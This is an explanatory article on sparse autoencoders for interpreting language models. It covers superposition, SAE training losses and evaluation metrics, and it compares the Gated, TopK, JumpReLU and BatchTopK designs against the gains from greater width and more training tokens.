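# Better designs or wider dictionaries: what improves sparse autoencoders

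## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what would make one better?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger network (the subject model, usually a language model) into parts that people can try to name. For each piece of text, the SAE rewrites the subject model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items from a very long list, and researchers look at what each item responds to. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its components do.

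Two papers from the autumn of 2023 set the pattern for most later work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that an SAE's units were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used an SAE to decompose one layer of a small model. Since then, researchers have tried to improve SAEs either by changing the design or by keeping it and training a bigger SAE on more data.

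### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Interpreting these neurons one at a time mostly fails because they are often polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

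The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. This interference stays low when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. A space of many dimensions also holds exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular, so many features can fit with little overlap.

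How far this carries over to real language models is less settled. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons do not prove that it carries over either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features start on perpendicular axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although their directions still do not overlap. SAEs therefore rest on a plausible hypothesis about how networks store information.

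### How the autoencoder rewrites an activation

If the hypothesis holds, an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. An SAE has to recover the few directions that went into that sum. This is impossible in general, because there are more unknown strengths than numbers in the activation.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show how different mixtures can produce the same point. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), three directions spread evenly around a plane. A dark red, made of one third red and nothing else, is at (0.33, 0), and so is a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. Sparsity makes it possible to decompose the point, because if each colour may use at most two of the three directions, the salmon is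 ruled out and only the dark red remains.

The SAE learns its directions from unlabelled activations, while the subject model stays fixed. It has two layers. For an activation x of d numbers and an autoencoder with n units, where n is normally much larger than d, the original design is:

Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The units are called latents. Each row of the matrix E produces a signal for one latent, and the bias b shifts that signal. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, z, is a list of n latent activations, most of them zero. Each column of D is the direction for one latent. The decoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their activations, then adds a fixed offset, the vector c. A latent is a trained unit that may or may not correspond to a feature of the subject model.

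Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D by the same factor.

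We can build a small SAE with two dimensions and three latents from the colour directions. Suppose E and D both use the three directions, c is zero, every entry of b is −0.2, and λ is 0.4. The activation is x = (2, 0), which is red at strength 2.

| Latent | Direction | Signal from E | After adding b | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |
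| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |

The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the loss is 0.76. ReLU has removed the false signals on green and blue, as intended, but the red latent is 1.8 when the true strength is 2. A value of 2 would reduce the error to zero but raise the loss to 0.80, so minimising the loss gives the wrong strength for this activation. This underestimate is called shrinkage. It is a known side effect of L1 penalties, and much of the later work on design began as an attempt to remove it.

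Adding green at strength 1 moves the activation to (1.5, 0.87). The signals become 1.5 for red, 0 for green and −1.5 for blue. Interference from red exactly cancels green's own signal, so the green latent stays inactive. The decoder returns (1.3, 0), and the squared error is 0.79, about a quarter of the activation's squared length. The encoder misses one of the two active features even though all three directions are correct. A trained encoder need not copy the decoder's directions as this one does. Using two dimensions also exaggerates the problem, because any three directions in a plane include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.5 in size. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the corresponding lower limit on the largest overlap is only about 0.036, even for a very large number of directions.

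There are algorithms for this problem that are stronger than one matrix and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker method because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger one might recover features that the subject model cannot use, since that model is itself built from matrices and simple nonlinearities.

### What researchers measure

The width of an SAE is its total number of latents, n. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

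L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. All three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had an L0 below 300.

Reconstruction error, or MSE, is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. Researchers often divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, which corresponds to an error of 0.35 or less on this scale.

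Squared error weights a direction by how much it varies, which can differ a lot from how much it affects the subject model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's predictions.

Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions directly. Researchers put x̂ in place of x while the subject model runs, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

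Loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the subject model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. The score is 1 if the swap does no harm and 0 if it does as much harm as the zeros.

Even a flawed SAE can score high on this scale, because replacing the activation with zeros damages the model's predictions enormously. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. But with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Some papers replace the activation with its mean instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two kinds of score are not comparable.

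A dead latent is one that never fires over a large sample, by convention 10 million tokens. Once a latent stops firing, training does little to correct it, so it tends to stay dead. Larger SAEs have a bigger share of dead latents. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the share was about 2% in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest therefore had only roughly 12 million working latents, so an SAE's nominal width can be a poor guide to its working size. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% at 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

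Reconstruction error tends to fall as L0 rises, because a sum with more terms can come closer to its target. Measuring both for a single SAE is therefore not enough to judge its design. Researchers train several SAEs with different values of λ, plot error against L0, and connect the best points. The resulting curve, called the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, shows the lowest error that a method reaches at each L0, so a better method has a lower curve.

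Because λ fixes L0 only indirectly, the points on two designs' curves may fall at different L0 values. In an invented example, an old design has an error of 0.30 at an L0 of 50 and 0.22 at an L0 of 100, while a new one has 0.24 at an L0 of 70. To compare such curves, Gao and colleagues draw straight lines between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes. This would put the old design's error at about 0.26 at an L0 of 70, so the new design's error is about 7% lower at the same L0. A comparison at one L0 proves little, because the curves can cross. Karvonen and colleagues advise training at several L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents.

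### Two routes to a lower frontier

One way to try to improve a sparse autoencoder is to change its design, meaning the activation function, the architecture or the training objective. This might help because, as the worked example shows, the original design uses one signal to determine both whether a latent fires and how strongly, and the L1 penalty distorts the strength. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders control firing in other ways, and the Matryoshka design changes what the latents have to reconstruct.

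The other way to improve an SAE is to keep the same design but increase its width and the number of training tokens. A wider SAE has more directions to choose from, so the sum of those it chooses can fit each activation more closely. More tokens give each latent more examples to learn from, which matters most for rare features. Bricken and colleagues judged subjectively that more training data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

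This second route has a simple price. The encoder holds n × d weights and the decoder holds another n × d. In a straightforward implementation every training token passes through all of them. On the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, counting both the forward pass and the correction of the weights, training on T tokens costs about

Compute ≈ 12 × n × d × T

For a given subject model and layer, d is fixed, so the number of operations is proportional to width times tokens. Templeton and colleagues use the same rule to plan their training runs. The formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for the widest SAE of Bricken and colleagues, which has 131,072 latents, d = 512 and 8 billion training examples. That is 256 times the figure for their narrowest SAE on the same data.

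Wider SAEs need more training tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the SAE's width. Doubling the width therefore requires about 50% more tokens, and because each token also takes about twice the compute, total training compute roughly triples.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that training one SAE takes orders of magnitude less compute than training the subject model. But training a large collection of SAEs can take a lot of compute. According to Shi and colleagues, Gemma Scope, an open set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

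### Why the frontier is only a proxy

Both routes aim to lower the frontier, but a low frontier is not the end goal, as an extreme case shows. If the SAE for the colour plane had 360 latents instead of three, one for every degree of the circle, and its encoder kept only the strongest signal, any activation would lie within half a degree of some latent's direction. L0 would be 1, and the squared error would be below 0.01% of the activation's squared length. The three-colour SAE also used one latent for the red and green mixture, but it lost a quarter of the squared length.

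The 360 latents are useless as an explanation because they are just a lookup table of directions. Pure red activates the latent at 0 degrees, and two parts red with one part green activates the latent at 30 degrees. The code doesn't show that both contain red, and no latent responds to green wherever it is present. With infinitely many latents, the error falls to zero in any number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both give this infinitely wide SAE with one active latent as the reason not to trust the frontier on its own.

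Nobody could build such a table for a real language model, because the number of directions needed grows too quickly with the number of dimensions. But a wider SAE can still lower its error partly by covering the space more finely, without getting any closer to the features that the subject model uses. Gao and colleagues therefore say that it isn't fair to compare error between SAEs of different widths. Error at the dense end of the frontier is no more informative, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions.

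Between these extremes, the frontier is somewhat informative. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low training loss, at a sensible value of λ, tended to have interpretable latents, though they called the loss an imperfect guide. Karvonen and colleagues treat a good frontier as necessary but not sufficient. Bricken and colleagues had spent quite some time looking for a single metric to guide their work and found none satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the code and the leftover error, could score runs with hundreds of active latents better than sparser ones. They instead combined reconstruction error with counts of how often latents fire, tests on toy models and manual inspection of the latents.

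The qualities that people want from an SAE are easier to name than to measure:

- A latent should match a concept, firing when the concept is present and staying silent otherwise. Sparsity can work against this through feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases.
- A person or a language model should be able to describe the latent well enough to predict where it fires.
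- Changing a latent should change one thing and leave the rest alone, so that an edit can move Paris to Japan in the subject model's answers while Parisians go on speaking French.

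## How far did each new design move the frontier at fixed width?

In 2024 researchers published four designs that lower the sparsity-reconstruction frontier without adding latents: Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. All four address the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

### What the L1 penalty does to one latent

Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction is correct, and an activation that contains the feature at strength s. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is

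Loss = (s − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss with respect to z is −2(s − z) + λ, which is zero at z = s − λ/2. The best value is therefore too low by λ/2, however strong the feature is. With λ = 0.4 and s = 2, the best value is 1.8, the value the red latent had in the colour example. A feature of strength 0.5 comes out as 0.3, 40% too low, and a feature weaker than 0.2 comes out as 0.

If the penalty were instead a fixed λ for each active latent, whatever its activation, a latent that fires would do best at exactly z = s, where its only loss is λ. Switching it off would add an error of s², so it should fire whenever s² is larger than λ. With λ = 0.4, features stronger than 0.63 keep their full strength and weaker ones go to zero. This is much closer to what people want from an SAE, but it is hard to train. Training works by following slopes, and the slope of this penalty is zero almost everywhere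 because a small change to the weights usually doesn't change the number of active latents. The L1 penalty is used as a substitute because it does have a slope.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), measured shrinkage in trained SAEs with a ratio γ. This is the number by which all of an SAE's reconstructions should be divided to minimize squared error, so it is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 for one that shrinks. In the one-latent example it is 1.8/2 = 0.9. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 28 had a γ of 0.88, and one with an L0 of 10 had 0.77. Shrinkage is worse for sparser codes because they need a larger λ.

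### Gated: separate signals for firing and strength

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses separate signals for whether a latent fires and how strongly, so that the L1 penalty can apply to the first alone:

Gate: g = E_gate(x − c) + b_gate

Strength: m = ReLU(E_mag(x − c) + b_mag)

Latent activation: z = m where g > 0, and 0 elsewhere

A second full encoder matrix would make the SAE 50% larger. To avoid this, each row of E_mag is a multiple of the corresponding row of E_gate. Each latent therefore has a single encoder direction, and the design adds only two numbers per latent, a scale and a bias for computing its strength. When the researchers tried two independent matrices, the results were slightly worse.

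The gate is either open or closed, so it too has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The training loss gets round this by using the positive part of the gate signal:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + … + ReLU(gₙ)) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction that a frozen copy of the decoder makes from ReLU(g). The penalty pushes the gate signals down, and the third term pushes them back up where a latent helps rebuild x. Neither term changes the separate scale and bias that set the latent's strength. The copy is frozen because performance dropped when the shrunken gate signals could also train the decoder.

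Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the compute of each training step at the same width. Training time usually increases by much less than that, because much of it is spent running the subject model or reading stored activations.

To keep training compute equal, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. They compared the designs on a one-layer model called GELU-1L, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. These are some of their results for Gemma-7B's residual stream:

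| Layer | Design | Width | Live latents | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | ReLU | 196,608 | 98% | 14.3 | 96.8% |
| 13 | Gated | 131,072 | 99% | 13.1 | 99.3% |
| 20 | ReLU | 196,608 | 88% | 27.8 | 97.15% |
| 20 | Gated | 131,072 | 97% | 12.3 | 97.14% |
| 20 | Gated | 131,072 | 99% | 28.0 | 98.5% |
| 27 | ReLU | 196,608 | 2% | 27.6 | 47.1% |
| 27 | Gated | 131,072 | 32% | 25.9 | 85.3% |

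At layer 20, the Gated SAE matches the ReLU SAE's loss recovered with 12.3 active latents instead of 27.8. At an L0 of about 28, putting the reconstruction into Gemma raises its prediction loss by 0.25 with the Gated SAE and by 0.49 with the ReLU SAE. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports that Gated SAEs need half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. In all but a few of the Gated runs, γ is also close to 1, which means there is almost no shrinkage.

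The much larger gap at layer 27 is harder to attribute to the gate because almost all of the ReLU SAE's latents were dead there. It had about 3,300 working latents, compared with roughly 42,000 in the Gated SAE. Layer 13 is a cleaner test because nearly every latent was alive in both. The unrecovered share of loss still fell from 3.2% with the ReLU SAE to less than 1% with the Gated SAE, so dead latents can't explain the whole improvement.

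The advantage of Gated SAEs over ReLU SAEs can also disappear when L0 is high. On the attention output of layer 20, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 149 recovered 95.0% of the loss, while a Gated SAE with an L0 of 178 recovered 94.7%.

Most of the gain comes from something other than undoing shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L, froze their directions, and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents fixed in their own SAEs and searched for the activations that would minimise the error. In ReLU SAEs the activations tended to rise, as they should if the penalty had shrunk them, but the correction closed only part of the gap to TopK.

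The rest must come from which latents fire and what directions they have. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also discarded the trained encoders and used a stronger search algorithm to pick latents from each decoder. With this algorithm, Gated decoders were only slightly better than ReLU decoders. The best ReLU decoder, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, roughly matched the best Gated decoder, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. This suggests that a ReLU SAE can learn good directions when the penalty is weak, but that the stronger penalty needed for a sparse code makes them worse.

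### TopK: choose the number of active latents directly

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the k largest signals for each token and sets the rest to zero, an idea that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published in 2013:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

L0 is now k by construction, so there is no need to search for a λ that gives the right sparsity. The loss also doesn't reward smaller latent activations. In the colour example with k = 1, the activation (2, 0) gives a red latent of exactly 2 and zero error.

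The mixture of red and green shows how much this repairs. The signals were 1.5 for red, 0 for green and −1.5 for blue. With k = 2, the encoder keeps red and green, but green's value is still zero. The error falls from 0.79 to 0.75, so shrinkage caused only 0.04 of the original error, and interference between the directions caused the rest.

Picking the largest signals does nothing for latents that never win a place. The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive them, called AuxK, works in four steps:

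1. During training, they flag the latents that have gone dead.
2. For each token, they compute the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂.
3. They take the dead latents with the largest signals, typically 512 of them, and use these to build an estimate ê of that error.
4. They add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, multiplied by a small constant, typically 1/32.

The extra term raises the training cost by only about 10%.

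The main comparison used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a width of 32,768. TopK had a lower frontier than ReLU and ProLU, an earlier threshold design by Glen Taggart, and was comparable to Gated. The other SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, so unequal numbers of dead latents don't affect this comparison as they do the one at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. The gap between TopK and ReLU grew with width, and it was larger when Gao and colleagues measured the damage to GPT-2's predictions than when they measured squared error.

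Anthropic researchers repeated part of this work and published the result on Transformer Circuits, the company's interpretability site. They found that Gated and TopK SAEs were both significantly better than the L1-penalised SAE and performed similarly to each other. Anthropic had proposed neither design, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

Some of the benefit may be available without a new design. Gao and colleagues noticed that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes works better than training with a penalty strong enough to give the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raised the same possibility, since ReLU SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly and could be pruned. Comparisons with plain ReLU SAEs therefore probably overstate how much the new designs improve on a ReLU SAE adjusted in this way.

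TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token. The trained SAE also adapts to its k, so if users raise k after training, the error falls a little and then rises substantially. Training on two values of k at once fixes this but slightly increases the error at the original k.

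### JumpReLU: learn a threshold for each latent

JumpReLU returns to the fixed charge per active latent and finds a way to train it. It comes from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, a paper that shares its lead author and several others with the Gated work. The activation function leaves a signal s alone if it exceeds a threshold θ, and otherwise sets it to zero:

JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

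Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Suppose a latent's signal is 2 when its feature is present, and interference can raise it to 0.5 when the feature is absent. A ReLU with no bias outputs the false 0.5. A bias of −0.5 removes it but also reduces the 2 to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the false 0.5 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

Each latent has its own threshold, and the difficulty is learning it. For a single token, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the output, so the loss has no slope in θ. But the average loss over many tokens does have one. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens whose signal was just above it. On each of those tokens, the loss saves λ and gains some squared error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

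(extra squared error from switching the latent off at θ − λ) × (density of signals at θ)

The extra error is an average over the tokens whose signal is at θ. Training can estimate this slope from the tokens whose signals fall in a narrow window of width ε around θ. In practice, this means replacing the true slopes with invented ones when the error passes back through the network, a trick called a straight-through estimator. For signals inside the window the invented slopes are

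Slope of JumpReLU(s) with respect to θ: −θ/ε

Slope of the number of active latents with respect to θ: −1/ε

and outside it they are zero. If the window is too narrow, few tokens fall into it and the estimate is noisy. If it is too wide, the estimate is biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used ε = 0.001 on activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. In the one-latent case the two effects balance when θ² = λ, which is the cut-off that we found earlier for a fixed charge.

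The JumpReLU encoder can represent the same functions as the earlier Gated SAE encoder. In the published Gated design, the two encoder matrices share their directions, so the gate and strength can be rewritten algebraically as a JumpReLU whose threshold depends on the latent's scale and two biases. Any difference in performance between the two designs must therefore come from training. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, because it needs one reconstruction per step where Gated needs two, and it avoids the partial sort that TopK uses to find its largest signals.

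The researchers compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, giving every SAE a width of about 131,000 and 8 billion training tokens. They trained SAEs at three layers and at three places in each: the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP (the part of the layer that contains its neurons). They measured fidelity by how much the reconstruction raised Gemma's prediction loss. At a given L0, JumpReLU was consistently better than Gated, and at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. Taking into account that JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, the researchers call it a "mild improvement" on existing methods.

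Dead latents probably don't explain why Gated SAEs did worse. At layer 20, around 40% of the latents were dead in SAEs trained with the original Gated loss, even though the researchers periodically reset them. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had few dead latents, and JumpReLU needed neither resets nor an auxiliary loss. But Gated SAEs trained with a revised penalty that avoids dead latents without resets had about the same frontier as the original Gated SAEs.

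Another possible explanation for JumpReLU's gain over Gated is that JumpReLU, like TopK, has more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. These are fewer than 0.06% of all latents, but in an SAE with 131,072 latents that could be up to about 79. Together, 79 such latents would supply about eight or more of the active latents on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 is mostly below 100. The authors consider it plausible that Gated SAEs are already near the best frontier possible without such latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's gain comes from latents that people may not want.

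### BatchTopK: share the budget across tokens

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) made a small change to TopK, which uses exactly k latents for every token. In a training batch of B tokens, BatchTopK instead keeps the B × k largest activations across the whole batch. The average L0 is still k, but each token can use more or fewer latents.

An invented batch of two tokens, with k = 2, shows the effect:

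| Token | Signals | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 2 |

If the latents' directions are perpendicular and together rebuild each activation exactly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped signals. With both methods using four latents in total, the error is 9.35 for TopK and 0.51 for BatchTopK. The example exaggerates the gain because real tokens rarely differ so neatly.

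As it stands, a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would make the SAE awkward to interpret. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest surviving activation from each of several batches and use the result as a fixed threshold for all latents. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared θ. The training loss is the squared error plus the same auxiliary term for dead latents as in TopK.

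The comparison between BatchTopK and TopK used SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. Their widths ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the width was 16,384 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK generally had lower squared error than TopK and degraded the subject model's predictions less. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token, and in the trained SAEs some tokens activated a single latent while others activated more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries little information, activated very few.

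Whether BatchTopK beats JumpReLU depends on the subject model and the measure. At every sparsity on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower squared error at every k, but its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than JumpReLU's did, except at k = 16.

The standard JumpReLU loss requires a compute-intensive search over λ to reach a chosen L0, so Bussmann and colleagues present direct control of L0 as an advantage over JumpReLU. However, *Jumping Ahead* already contains a variant that penalises the distance between L0 and a target. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way came close to their targets and had a similar frontier.

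### Where the original papers disagree

The four sets of results are hard to line up, because each paper set up its comparison differently:

| New design | Compared with | Subject model | Width of the rivals | Fidelity measure | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | ReLU | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | 1.5 times wider | Loss recovered | Same fidelity at about half the L0 |
| TopK | ReLU, ProLU, Gated | GPT-2 small | Equal | Squared error and prediction loss | Better than ReLU, comparable to Gated |
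| JumpReLU | Gated, TopK | Gemma 2 9B | Equal | Mainly prediction loss | Better than Gated, equal to or slightly better than TopK |
| BatchTopK | TopK, JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | Equal | Squared error and prediction loss | Better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU |

In their 2026 review of superposition, Shi and colleagues make this criticism of the Gated and TopK papers in particular. The comparisons differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and prevent dead latents, and their observations about dead latents conflict.

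Gated looks worse than it would at fixed width because the ReLU baselines had 50% more latents. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the comparison on GELU-1L at equal width, the gap was larger. A halving of L0 is therefore, if anything, a cautious estimate of what the design gains at fixed width. The difference in width also means that one cannot compare Gated with TopK by subtracting one paper's margin over ReLU from the other's.

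Loss recovered and the rise in prediction loss give the same ranking of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, because one is a rescaling of the other. Squared error can reverse that ranking. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU mostly did better on prediction loss.

The Gated design had few dead latents on GPT-2 small in Gao and colleagues' runs, but around 40% of its latents were dead at one layer of Gemma 2 9B in *Jumping Ahead*. SAEs with the same loss can evidently train well or badly depending on the subject model, the layer and the settings, so a rival design that loses in a new paper may simply have been harder to tune. This is less of a concern for Gated in *Jumping Ahead*, where the people training it included its inventors, than for JumpReLU in the BatchTopK paper, where the SAEs were trained on an eighth as many tokens as in *Jumping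 Ahead* and at about four times the learning rate (the size of each training step).

Bussmann and colleagues object that *Jumping Ahead* compared SAEs with significantly different L0 values because it picked the runs closest to a target. This objection applies to the study in which people rated latents, which used SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. It does not affect the frontier curves, which plot each SAE at its actual L0.

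### One large step and several small ones

Despite these mismatches, the papers roughly agree on how much each design helped. Replacing the L1-penalised ReLU design with a newer one roughly halves the number of active latents needed for the same fidelity. The Gated paper found this on three subject models, and Gao and colleagues and the Anthropic researchers both confirmed a clear gain over ReLU. Among the newer designs, TopK performs about as well as Gated, the JumpReLU paper describes JumpReLU as a mild improvement, and BatchTopK beats TopK but is sometimes better and sometimes worse than JumpReLU. These later differences are small enough that a different subject model or fidelity measure could reverse some of them.

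The designs also have much in common, which may be why the later improvements are small. Each multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a cut-off, and keeps the signals that pass it, with no L1 penalty on their strength. Gated and JumpReLU have one cut-off per latent, TopK has one per token, and BatchTopK has one per batch during training and a single fixed one afterwards. Once the strengths are right, the designs can differ only in where they put the cut-off and which directions they learn.

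Gains from other kinds of change may not add to the gain from Gated SAEs. Shi and colleagues give the example of end-to-end training, which fits the SAE to the subject model's output instead of its activations. This reportedly also improved sparsity by about a factor of two over the ReLU design, but they found no matched comparison with Gated SAEs and no test of the two together.

The September 2026 review still describes SAE design largely in terms of the four 2024 methods. BatchTopK has the clearest influence on later work, because the 2025 Matryoshka design selects latents the same way. BatchTopK itself keeps part of JumpReLU, whose activation function it uses after training.

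## How far do extra width and training tokens move the frontier?

Instead of changing the design, researchers can train a wider SAE on more tokens. The most detailed measurements of how much this helps come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4. They used 64-token contexts and took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. They report reconstruction error relative to the error from always predicting the mean.

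### Stopping at a compute budget or at convergence

Researchers who study language model scaling usually fix a compute budget and look for the lowest error within it. The best model is often one that would still improve with more training. Gao and colleagues did the same with SAEs and found that error fell as a power law in compute, so each doubling multiplies the error by about the same factor. The smallest SAEs didn't fit the trend.

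Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each compute budget, they looked for the split between latents and training steps that gave the lowest training loss. The loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to decide how long to train their SAE with 34 million latents. Most of those latents ended up dead, so a split that minimises the loss can still leave much of the width unused.

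Gao and colleagues call the fixed-budget approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People train language models for their predictions but SAEs for their latents, so a low error from a half-trained SAE isn't what they want. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, the point where further training hardly lowers the error, to find the lowest error their method can reach at each width with unlimited compute. In practice, they would stop somewhere between the fixed-budget point and convergence. They lacked the compute to bring their SAE with 16 million latents to convergence, although they trained it on 40 billion tokens.

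### One formula for width and sparsity

For the SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula to the error at width n with k active latents:

Error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The other one doesn't contain n, so in this formula no amount of width reduces it. It is usually called the irreducible loss, or the floor. With k = 32 the formula becomes

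Error = 1.49 × n^(−0.1626) + 0.199

Each doubling of the width therefore removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Some values for two widths and two sparsity levels are:

| Width | k | Error above the floor | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2^17) | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 2,097,152 (2^21) | 32 | 0.140 | 0.199 | 0.339 |
| 131,072 (2^17) | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
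| 2,097,152 (2^21) | 128 | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.263 |

At k = 32, making the SAE 16 times wider lowers the error from about 0.42 to 0.34. Raising k to 128 at the original width lowers it by about as much. To match the reduction from raising k with width alone, the SAE would need roughly 19 times as many latents.

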